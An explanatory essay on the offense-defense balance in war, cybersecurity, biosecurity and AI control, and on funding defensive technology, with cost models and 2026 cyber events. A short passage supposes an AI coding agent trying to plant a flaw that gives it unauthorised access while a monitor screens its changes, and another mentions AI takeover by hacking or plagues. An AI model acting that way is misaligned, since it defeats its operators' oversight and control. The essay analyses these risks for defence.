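# The offense-defense balance in cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI control, and whether hackathons, grants and prizes can shift it toward defence

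## What does it mean for a balance to favour defenders?

The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to stop the attack. Scholars of war developed the idea to explain why states fight more in some periods than in others. Researchers and funders have since applied it to cybersecurity, where AI systems help attackers find and exploit software flaws; to biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous pathogens; and to AI control, safety measures that should hold even if an AI system is trying to defeat them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), harms become rarer and milder when the balance moves toward defence, and more likely or more damaging when it moves toward offence. Funders use hackathons, grants and prizes, among other methods, to try to move it toward defence.

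The offense-defense balance is the ratio of the cost of a successful attack to the cost of preventing it, for a given attacker, defender and goal. An essay from The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risks, illustrates this with invented countries. A flat country wants to seize half the territory of a mountainous neighbour. Suppose the invasion takes $3 billion of troops, aircraft and supply lines, and the neighbour can stop it with $1 billion of trenches and fortifications, a ratio of 3:1. Any ratio above 1:1 favours defenders, because stopping the attack costs less than carrying it out. Against a third country with a long, exposed coast, the same invader might need to spend only half as much as the defender, a ratio of 1:2, which favours the attacker.

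The ratio depends on the invader's goal. In the essay, it falls to 1:1 if the invader wants all of the mountainous country, and the essay argues more broadly that no single balance exists. The ratio also leaves out each side's budget, so a defender with a 3:1 advantage still loses to an attacker with five times as much to spend. Even when fortifications are cheap, a country has to build them to benefit.

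### Origins in the study of war

The modern form of the idea comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could also raid any coast and cut off anyone's trade. Since no world authority can guarantee that the navy won't be used to attack, other countries arm in response, and states that only want to keep what they have can end up in an arms race or a war.

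Jervis argued that how severe this dilemma is depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage, in his definition, when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. He expressed this in terms of money, asking whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar to offset a dollar of its rival's attacking power.

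The relative cost of defence and offence determines how an arms race runs. Suppose defence costs a third as much as offence. If a rival adds $90 million of attacking forces, the country can restore its security with $30 million. If the rival feels threatened by this and responds in the same proportion, it adds $10 million, the country adds a little over $3 million, and spending tapers off at a total of about $135 million. If defence instead costs three times as much as offence, the country must answer the first $90 million with $270 million, the rival responds with $810 million, and the race has no natural stopping point.

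A defensive advantage also removes the reason to strike first. A state that fears an attack can dig in and wait, which does not threaten other states. Weak states can hold off strong ones, or at least make conquest not worthwhile. However, beliefs about the balance can matter as much as the balance itself. Jervis's main example of a perceived offensive advantage is the years before 1914. Bismarck's wars had been quick and fairly cheap, so European leaders expected the next one to be the same, and both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. In fact, trenches and machine guns had already given defence the advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

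A defensive advantage calms states that are afraid, but it does much less to calm a state that wants to attack anyway. In Jervis's account of the Second World War, Britain and France expected defence to dominate and adopted a relaxed posture. That would have reassured a Germany content with its borders, but the actual Germany put its money and attention into finding a way around the expected stalemate.

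Twenty years later, Van Evera (1998) still held in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. By then, critics had complained that nobody agreed on what the balance was or could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) answered in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* with a ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Later writers borrowed this ratio. Glaser and Kaufmann thought the critics had exaggerated how hard the balance was to measure, and they endorsed the theory as sound overall.

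*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) suggests that a step toward defence does not always help. It models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because attacking is hard and a small army is enough to deter it. As offence gains, their welfare falls and then rises again, so they do worst somewhere in the middle. If that is right, moving a strongly offensive world only part of the way toward defence could leave states worse off. The result concerns states that arm against each other, and it is unclear how much of it applies to criminals or lone terrorists.

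### Who attacks and who defends

Outside the study of war, the two sides usually look less alike. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) treats society as a whole as the party under threat, rather than describing two rivals. This changes how a defensive advantage improves security. Jervis's states became safer partly because their neighbours stopped fearing them. A ransomware gang does not fear the hospital it attacks, so better defence has to work by making attacks fail or making them too expensive to try.

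In cybersecurity the attackers are criminals or states, and the defenders are the companies that write software, the organisations that run it and everyone who uses it. Criminals decide whether to attack based on profit, and *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the condition under which an attack stops being profitable. If an attack costs *c* to launch, gains *b* if it succeeds, and is detected and blocked with probability *p*, the attacker's expected payoff is *b*(1 − *p*) − *c*, which is positive only while *p* is below 1 − *c*/*b*. If an attack costs $20,000 and brings in $100,000, defenders have to block more than 80% of attempts before the attacker loses money on average. If they raise the cost to $60,000, blocking a little over 40% is enough. Defenders can therefore make attacks unprofitable by blocking more of them or by making each one more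 expensive.

Encryption is an example of a large defensive advantage. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try by guesswork, but adds almost no work for the key's owner. Ten extra bits multiply the attacker's work by about a thousand. Most of computer security favours defenders less, because an attacker can bypass the encryption through a flaw in the surrounding software. Corsi and colleagues point out that exploiting an existing flaw takes less coordination than defending everything. AI can change the costs on both sides. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws on the work of the scholar Rebecca Slayton to describe the balance as shifting if the most capable AI models cut attackers' costs faster than defenders'.

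In biosecurity, the attacker is a person, group or state that releases a pathogen, and the defender is the public and the health agencies, laboratories and vaccine makers that act on its behalf. The profit calculation is less useful here because someone who wants mass death, and would give up almost anything to cause it, has a very large *b*, which pushes the required *p* close to 100%. Against such an attacker, defence has to limit the damage as well as discourage the attempt.

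In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes what that might look like by imagining a new virus in 2042. Laboratories sequence it within days, pocket air testers are updated to detect it, and open instructions for making a vaccine in ordinary medical facilities are due within weeks. Filters in buildings have already cut transmission. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to bring the average number of people each patient infects below one, so the outbreak shrinks. A disease that might have been five times worse than Covid is gone in two months. The scenario is fictional, and it assumes that buildings have the filters and people own the testers before the virus appears.

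In AI control, the attacker is the AI system itself and the defenders are the people who run it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent write code on its servers, and the agent tries to plant a flaw that would later give it unauthorised access. The company can have a second system score every change for suspicion and send the most suspicious ones to an engineer. The balance would favour the company if this checking cost a small fraction of what the agent's work was worth, and if an agent of that ability could almost never get a flaw past it. The agent's side is better measured by its risk of exposure than by money, because the company can shut down or retrain an agent it catches. The roles of attacker and defender can also change. The Course Correct observes that people might have reason to strike first in a standoff with a misaligned system, meaning one whose aims differ from those its makers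 intended.

The three fields overlap. Buterin's examples of how an AI system could take over the world include hacking computers and creating a plague. On this view, secure software and fast vaccines are also defences against AI takeover, regardless of who funds them or why.

### From a theory of war to a funding programme

Jervis and his successors mostly treated the balance as a given, set by geography and technology, that statesmen had to work with. The idea of deliberately changing it has a separate history. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg identifies the Mohists as a very early example. These followers of the philosopher Mo Zi, in China's Warring States era, tried to make aggressive war impractical by spreading knowledge of defensive warfare and aiding cities under attack.

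The strategy is now called differential technology development. It means trying to have protective technologies arrive before the dangers they protect against, by speeding up work on them and slowing the development of dangerous technologies. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on how humanity might end.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a principle for people who fund and regulate research. It argues that funders should adjust the relative timing of technologies, because technologies affect each other's risks. Some reduce the danger from another technology, as a vaccine does for an engineered virus. Others are safer substitutes, as solar power is for coal. A funder who looks at each technology separately will miss these links. Governments have already done something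 similar by favouring low-emission energy, although in that case everyone knew which technologies were clean. In cybersecurity and AI, the safer technology is often less clear, because much of the technology is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for attack as well as defence.

Buterin gave the idea a wider audience. In late 2023 he published an essay, *My techno-optimism*, in reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen wanted faster technological progress in general. Buterin agreed that delay does great harm, but he thought that the direction of progress also matters and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right one. He called his alternative d/acc, which others write as def/acc, for defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people instead of slowing technology in general.

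Buterin's argument is political as well as technical. He thinks small, free communities can look after themselves when defence is easy, but he expects easy attack to bring a period of everyone fighting everyone, followed by rule by the strongest. So *d/acc* rejects defence that depends on a powerful central authority, since that authority can become the danger. It also rejects a general slowdown, on the grounds that whoever cheats will get ahead. Buterin accepts that restraint sometimes works for a while, and gives the limited spread of nuclear weapons as an example.

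The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that building vaccines, filters and secure software takes decades, while AI that surpasses humans may be only a few years away, so someone has to slow down the bad technologies as well as speed up the good ones. Defensive acceleration had left out that half of Bostrom's strategy, and Buterin concedes much of the point. He supports making people legally liable for the harm AI does, including the owners of any equipment an AI system hijacks. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He sees both as temporary measures to give defences time to mature. So even the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration does not claim that building defences would be enough if dangerous AI arrived soon.

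Some institutions have nonetheless taken up the idea. In its interview with Buterin, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours pointed listeners to a def/acc programme at Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies. The Course Correct reports that OpenAI describes its Rosalind Biodefense project as a way to advance defensive acceleration in biology.

Buterin argues that defensive work needs donors because many defences are public goods, which help very large numbers of people but are hard to charge for. Giving the designs away, as he prefers, makes it even harder to earn a living from them. He also takes seriously the complaint that this kind of funding rewards what sounds good and favours insiders. He notes that in funding rounds decided by public support, visible applications tend to win money while the background software they depend on gets none.

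Three ways of paying for defence recur in these fields. A hackathon is a short event, often a single weekend, at which small teams build a prototype and show it to judges. There was a def/acc hackathon in November 2025. A grant is money that a funder pays in advance for proposed work. An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance and pays only to whoever reaches a stated goal. Grants are push funding, which pays for effort, and prizes are pull funding, which pays for results. If a grant-funded project fails, the funder loses the money, whereas a team that fails to win a prize loses what it spent itself.

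## Is there one balance, and how does it move as both sides spend more?

Funders who want to shift the balance toward defence have to decide which balance they mean. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) argued that cyberspace as a whole has no such balance, although many officials and analysts assume it favours attackers. On Slayton's account, analysts can compare attack with defence only for a particular operation between adversaries with particular skills and goals. Slayton also thinks they should subtract each side's costs from the value of what it stands to gain, rather than compare costs alone.

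Skills matter because complex systems contain many vulnerabilities, and a defender is unlikely to find all of them before an attacker finds one. Good management offsets some of this disadvantage. A company can check its code for common errors before release, scan its systems constantly and install updates promptly. It also has complete access to its own system, which an attacker lacks. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a policy brief for International Security, Slayton attributes most failures of cyber defence to poor management.

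The attacker's goal matters because making a machine break in a particular way costs more than stealing data. Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. To sabotage the centrifuges covertly, the attackers had to know how Iran controlled the pressure inside them. Engineers tend to pass on such knowledge in person rather than write it down, so the attackers needed spies on the ground as well as hackers. By Slayton's estimate, Stuxnet probably cost its makers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months.

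Stuxnet therefore favoured the defender on cost. The attackers went ahead anyway, because both sides valued the outcome far more than the money they were spending on it. Stuxnet is a single covert operation with uncertain costs, so it can't show that sabotage usually costs more than protection, but it is evidence against the idea that attacking is always cheaper.

### When either side could attack

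Two rival states have at least two balances between them, one for each direction of attack. The Course Correct illustrates this with the flat country and its mountainous neighbour. When the flat country invades, the ratio is 3:1, which favours the defender. If the neighbour has built its army for attack and the flat country is badly exposed, the ratio for an invasion in the other direction could be 1:6.

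For each dollar its neighbour spends, the flat country has to spend $3 when it attacks and $6 when it defends. The neighbour therefore has the advantage either way, but its advantage is twice as large when it attacks. Both countries do relatively better by attacking, even though the balance strongly favours the defender when the flat country attacks.

The essay multiplies the ratios to get what it calls the compound balance, a measure it credits to Glaser and Kaufmann. Here 3:1 times 1:6 gives 1:2, and a result below 1:1 means that both sides prefer to attack. If the flat country fortifies its border until the second ratio is 1:1, the compound balance becomes 3:1 and both sides prefer to defend. If fortification only improved the second ratio to 1:4, the compound balance would be 3:4 and both sides would still prefer to attack.

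The compound balance shows which option is relatively better for each country. It can't show that either will start a war, since a country may prefer peace to both options. The essay leaves who moves first to game theory and context. The measure also requires two parties that could each attack the other, so it has little use for a hospital and a ransomware gang, because the hospital isn't deciding whether to attack.

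The essay's example then adds a third country, which has secretly stockpiled a contagious pathogen but has never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The flat country's new walls would help contain an outbreak inside its borders, so the third country could release the pathogen there with less risk to itself. The essay gives this second conflict a compound balance of 1:50. The geometric mean of that and the improved 3:1 is about 1:4, so the overall balance among the three countries now favours attack. The walls improved the balance in the first conflict but, like some other defensive technologies, made the overall situation less stable. The result depends on the averaging method, and the essay leaves open how balances should be combined. If one successful attack would be catastrophic, the worst balance may matter more than the average.

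### Why growing investment can help attackers first

Even with the opponents and their goals fixed, the balance can move as both sides spend more. A common definition obscures this by expressing the balance as a single ratio of attacker to defender spending. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, a fixed ratio of 3:1 implies that the attacker needs $6 million to beat a defender who spends $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this need not be true.

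Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, a rule that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments by the two sides. This lets them raise both sides' spending in the same proportion and see who gains. A border wall shows why the amounts matter. If the defender can afford only half a wall, the attacker walks around it. Twice the money closes the gap and buys much more than twice the protection. In 1940, Germany exploited the fact that France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border. Cost was a significant reason for leaving it short, and they think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

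Their model of cyberattacks has the same shape. A system has *N* vulnerabilities, and the attacker and the defender each find some of them at random. The attacker wants to find ones that the defender has missed. If the attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* vulnerabilities and the defender enough to find *D*, the expected number that only the attacker finds is *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*. In a system with ten vulnerabilities, that number is 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and zero if each finds all ten.

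The ratio of attacker to defender effort moves in the same way. Suppose the attacker wants to hold one useful vulnerability on average. If the defender puts in one unit of effort, the attacker needs about 1.1 units. If the defender puts in five, the attacker needs only two, so the ratio falls from 1.1:1 to 1:2.5 in the attacker's favour. If the defender puts in nine, the attacker needs ten, and beyond that the attacker can't reach the goal. More defensive effort raises the effort the attacker needs throughout, but in the middle of the range each extra unit raises it by less than one unit.

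A simpler version gives the chance of a breach instead of a count. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side finds each flaw independently with probability *s*. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is *s*(1 − *s*). The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten flaws is 1 − (1 − *s*(1 − *s*))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker holds a flaw the defender missed, 10 flaws | The same, 100 flaws |
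|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 63% |
| 10% | 61% | over 99% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% |
| 90% | 61% | over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | 63% |

This simplified model assumes that defenders patch a flaw as soon as they find it and that nobody adds new flaws. Under those assumptions, better tools for both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. When both sides find 90% of ten flaws, the attacker still has a 61% chance of finding one the defender missed, the same as when both find 10%. In a program with 100 flaws, the defender isn't safe even when both sides find 99%.

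The early danger arises because the attacker improves too. If both sides start at 10% and only the defender rises to 50%, the attacker's chance in the ten-flaw program falls from 61% to 40%. So a tool that only defenders can use helps at any level of investment, whereas a dual-use tool might do harm before it helps. In practice, defenders may find AI tools harder to adopt than attackers do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defenders in critical sectors have difficulty adopting these tools because there are no standard ways to assure their quality, a constraint attackers don't face.

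The result could also change if both sides have similar tools that find the same flaws. An attacker gains nothing from an AI system that finds only what the defender's has already found. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. They expect it to favour defenders decisively in the long run if tools can find a large majority of a system's flaws faster than new ones appear.

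The pattern holds only for attacks where a defender can eventually cover every route, and where covering a route stops an attack that uses it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first condition, because interceptors miss and get in each other's way when there are too many. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, interceptors hit 80% of the time, and half the missiles that get through hit the ship. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average and a hundred produce ten, so the ship takes more hits as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for others to analyse.

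### New flaws and slow patches

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept the logic of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result but note that real software keeps changing as companies add features and suppliers change the underlying code, and that even patches can introduce new vulnerabilities. They also point out that the result assumes that defenders invest, which many organisations do not.

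*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats vulnerabilities as a queue, which each one leaves when the defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. The balance depends on how much patching the defender can do relative to the flow of new vulnerabilities. In one example, 100 vulnerabilities arrive per unit of time. A defender who can patch 100 in that time suffers about 7 successful exploits, while one who can patch 200 suffers 0.3. Defenders who can patch much faster than vulnerabilities arrive can thus get most of the benefit that defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis get from finding every vulnerability.

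Exploits can still rise when attackers and defenders speed up equally. When Yun and colleagues quadrupled the rates at which flaws arrive, attackers exploit them and defenders patch them in their model, the backlog stayed the same, but exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Attackers exploited the same share of flaws before defenders could patch them, but four times as many flaws arrived. When the defenders' rate stayed the same and the other two quadrupled, exploits reached 13.23.

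Yun and colleagues compared their model with records of more than 4,400 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects. The model closely reproduced the number open at a time, and the records showed that some stay open far longer than a simple average would suggest. These results support treating patching as a queue. They don't test the model's predictions about AI, because the records contain the dates when people found and fixed flaws but not when attackers exploited them.

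In a later model, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues' *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), doubling both sides' capabilities can have a more alarming result, leaving no upper limit on the average number of exploits per flaw. Attackers working on a flaw draw in others, so a flaw that stays open can attract a growing number of them. The average stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws, and also more slowly than their spare patching rate, meaning what is left after they keep up with new arrivals. In the starting case, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare patching at 0.20, and each flaw suffers 34 exploits on average. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises spare patching to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but it raises attacker growth to 0.55, which is faster than discovery. Most flaws still suffer a limited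 number of exploits, but the rare ones that stay hidden for a long time suffer so many that the average becomes infinite.

Doubling both sides' capabilities could be disastrous or helpful, depending on which steps AI speeds up. In the model, attackers join a crowd at one rate and leave at another once they have exploited the flaw. Cosandal and colleagues double the joining rate but hold the leaving rate fixed. If AI also let attackers finish and leave twice as fast, the crowd would grow at only 0.30, and the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, well below the original 34.

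This model's firmer lesson is that a defender with a fixed budget does best by keeping discovery and patching at the same pace, because the slower of the two limits how fast flaws get fixed. A grant for finding more flaws will do little for a project whose maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) drops a different assumption, that a defence keeps its value once paid for. In Bono's model, attackers spend part of their money on defeating the installed defences. The more defence there is, the more an attacker can gain by learning to evade it, so the defender's relative advantage shrinks as it invests more. Bono's defender can never find the last flaw, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's could, because the attacker keeps adapting.

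Bono argues that the defender's best answer is to share warnings across the places it protects. An organisation has many such places, such as email, laptops and online accounts, and its security staff have limited attention to divide among them. Suppose that with one place to protect, a small amount of extra attack is half as effective as the same amount of extra defence. With ten places and no sharing of warnings, extra attack becomes five times as effective as extra defence. If a warning in one place is fully useful in all the others, the ratio returns to one half. If it is half as useful elsewhere, the ratio is about 0.9, which still slightly favours the defender.

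The model treats sharing as free, which makes sharing look better than it is. Bono extends the argument to sharing between organisations, though this part is economic reasoning, not a formal result. Buying better protection partly diverts attackers to other companies, and a company that shares what it has seen helps everyone but captures little of the benefit. Companies would therefore buy too much private protection and share too little, leaving governments or donors to fund shared detection.

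### Do more layers make up for more attacks?

Most organisations put several imperfect defences in an attacker's way, such as passwords, firewalls, antivirus software and restricted permissions, rather than relying on finding every flaw. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) asks whether such layers could withstand a huge increase in attacks by AI agents. If an attempt gets past each of *n* layers with probability *p*, it gets past all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ.

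Suppose a system has five layers of defence, and each stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it. Only one attempt in 100,000 gets past all five, so a thousand attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a breach. A million attempts would almost certainly produce one, but adding three more layers brings the chance back down to about 1%. The attacker has to make ten times as many attempts to offset each layer the defender adds. This is encouraging for defenders, who can't add layers indefinitely because each one costs money and tends to make the system more annoying to use.

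The advantage largely disappears if attackers learn. In Lohn's extreme case, each layer stops an attacker only once, so ten attempts are enough to defeat five layers. In a milder case, each attempt still has a one-in-ten chance of breaking a layer, but broken layers stay broken. The attacker then fails about 45 times on average before getting through five layers, whereas an attacker who had to start over each time would need roughly 100,000 attempts. Three more layers add only 27 failures.

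Against such an attacker, the layers help mainly by giving the defender chances to detect the attack. If the defender notices 5% of attempts, an attacker who needs 45 of them escapes notice about 10% of the time. If the defender notices 20%, the attacker escapes notice about once in 23,000 campaigns. Lohn calculates that with 15 layers, each taking about 20 attempts to break, and a defender who notices 5% of attempts, the chance that any of 100,000 separate attackers gets through is below 5%. Doubling the number of layers or the detection rate would cut that chance to roughly one in a hundred million. These figures assume that a defender who catches an attacker can find and repair every layer that has failed, and that attackers don't tell each other what they have learned. Lohn thinks attackers would hesitate to share widely in case defenders were listening.

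All the calculations for attackers who don't learn assume that the layers fail independently. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) relaxes this assumption with a factor *f* that measures how much more likely a layer is to fail when another has failed. The chance of getting past every layer becomes *f*ⁿ⁻¹*p*ⁿ. If *f* is 5 in the five-layer example, an attempt that has beaten the first layer has an even chance against each of the rest. About one attempt in 160 then gets past all five layers, instead of one in 100,000, and at least one in a thousand attempts is almost certain to succeed. Offsetting a thousandfold rise in attacks takes ten more layers instead of three. If *f* is 10, an attempt that beats the first layer beats them all, so more layers add no protection.

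A shared weakness could do even more damage. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets around every layer at once, perhaps by stealing an administrator's password. A thousand attempts then have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and a million almost certainly will, however many layers there are. In that case the defender should spend its money on closing the shared route. The estimate based on three more layers is a best case, which holds only if the layers are different enough that beating one doesn't help an attacker beat the next.

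Attackers can be alike too, and that helps the defender. The copies of an ordinary computer worm all try the same thing, so a defence that stops one usually stops them all. Lohn's 2019 paper finds that similarity among attackers helps defenders more than similarity among defences hurts them. AI agents could remove this advantage by making each attempt different. But if thousands of agents run on the same model and tend to try the same things, a thousandfold rise in attempts would help the attacker much less than a thousandfold. Neither of Lohn's papers measures how alike real defences or real attackers are.

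## Who has the advantage in cybersecurity, and what would strengthen defenders?

By late 2026, AI had made cyberattacks cheaper and more common, mostly harming organisations that neglect ordinary precautions. AI has also helped defenders find flaws far faster than they did two years ago. But they fix flaws much more slowly than they find them, and many users then take weeks to install the fixes.

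### Structural advantages on each side

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from earlier research that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considers how AI might change each. The best-known argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once. They also choose whom to attack and when, so they can avoid well-protected targets. Defenders have to keep their systems running while protecting them, and they usually need more people's permission to make changes.

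Defenders' main advantage is that they control the systems under attack. A company can disconnect a server, delete a service nobody uses or refuse to buy software with a bad security record. Most organisations do this badly because they lack the expertise. Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI were widely available, small organisations could configure their systems as well as the best-defended large ones. They might become harder targets than large organisations, since they have fewer systems to attack.

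Defenders can also monitor their own networks and use as much computing power on them as they can afford. A defender can easily scan a gigabyte of its own software for flaws, while an intruder who scanned it on the victim's machines, or copied it out to scan elsewhere, would risk detection. This advantage disappears for open-source software, because anyone can download the code and study it on their own machines.

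Finally, defenders can set up offline backups, manual controls and paper ballots in advance to limit the damage that even a brilliant attacker can do. Automation can remove that limit. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car without a steering wheel, which nobody can drive by hand after an attack.

Lohn concluded that AI would help both attackers and defenders in some ways, and that no single answer covers all of them. In April 2025, models still made too many errors for anyone to trust them with much on their own, but they improved quickly. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, models went from finding under 20% of them at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

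### The evidence from 2026

In June 2026, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, forecast in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* that attackers would gain first and that defenders might gain more later. They expected attackers to gain first because AI can shorten the steps from finding a flaw to exploiting it, while much of defenders' work still takes time however good the software is. Defenders have to check that an alert is real, coordinate with other teams and change a live system without breaking it.

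The long-term forecast favours defenders because they can see far more of their own systems than attackers can. If AI agents can continuously check, patch and monitor a network, they will do it better the more of the network they can see. The National Academies say this advantage depends on years of investment. They also note that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI systems can do in attack or defence, so it may be hard to tell when the advantage has shifted.

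Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described a near-term problem for defenders in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). Automated tools need clear feedback, and an attacker's AI agent gets it when an attack works. Defenders often don't, because a quiet week may mean that the defences held or that nobody attacked. Mistakes also tend to harm defenders more. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a faulty patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

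Chismon advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat intelligence, and to judge riskier uses by how far their effects reach and whether staff can reverse them. His argument describes current tools and working habits, so some of it could become less true as these change. For example, a company that can test a patch on an accurate copy of its network and undo it within minutes has less reason to make an AI agent wait for approval.

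When Chismon wrote, the feared wave of attacks had not arrived. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

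These statements can all be true. Victims take time to notice and report attacks, so a rise that began in September might not show until November. They also measure different things. Some attackers may have used AI for attacks they would have made anyway, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks by more than the total. "A marked rise" isn't a count, so the size of the change is unclear.

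The November warning is more informative about who is at risk. Attackers had combined AI hacking tools built for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

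Cheaper attacks matter even when they are unoriginal. If an attack costs $20,000 to attempt and brings in $100,000 when it succeeds, defenders have to block more than 80% of attempts to make it unprofitable. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, they have to block more than 98%. An organisation secure enough to make attacks unprofitable in 2024 might therefore be worth attacking now, even if its security has not weakened.

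In *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes a widespread campaign in February against devices with weak passwords and no second login step. The attacker had little skill and used several commercial AI services to run it. GAO says AI also helps defenders, for example by finding flaws in source code and sorting through more network data than people can read. But it reports that cost, skills shortages and the difficulty of fitting new tools into old systems hold defenders back. One of its policy options is to require a human to authorise consequential actions by defensive AI, which would make mistakes less likely but preserve the delay that Chismon describes.

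On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised them to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. So far, events fit the National Academies' near-term forecast mainly for poorly defended targets, though more capable models could extend it to better-defended ones.

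### The race between patch and exploit

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before sites were patched. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

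By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reported no known mass exploitation. Defenders had found the flaws first, and websites had at least a few days to update. However, this emergency was unusually well publicised, and some sites gained time by blocking visitors. A hospital can't easily block access to its systems, and it may never hear about a flaw in the obscure software that runs its scanners.

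A patch protects users who install it but increases the risk to those who don't. Before the release, only people who know of the flaw can exploit it. Afterwards, everyone knows it exists, and the changed code shows roughly where it was. Attackers then work on an exploit while users are still updating.

Suppose attackers need 30 days after a release to build a working exploit. An organisation that updates in 5 days is never exposed, and one that takes 40 days is exposed for 10. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the fast organisation is exposed for 2 days and the slow one for 37, which is 27 more than before.

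The number of patches is growing as well. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. He added that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. His colleague Ollie Whitehouse had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported. Organisations that could barely keep up before will fall further behind, and each delayed update now leaves them exposed for longer.

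Slow patching can be a reasonable precaution. Operators of hospitals, factories and power stations test updates carefully because an update that stops their machines can do as much harm as an attack. Some have equipment they can switch off only a few times a year. AI could shorten the testing, but operators would still have to schedule downtime to install the updates.

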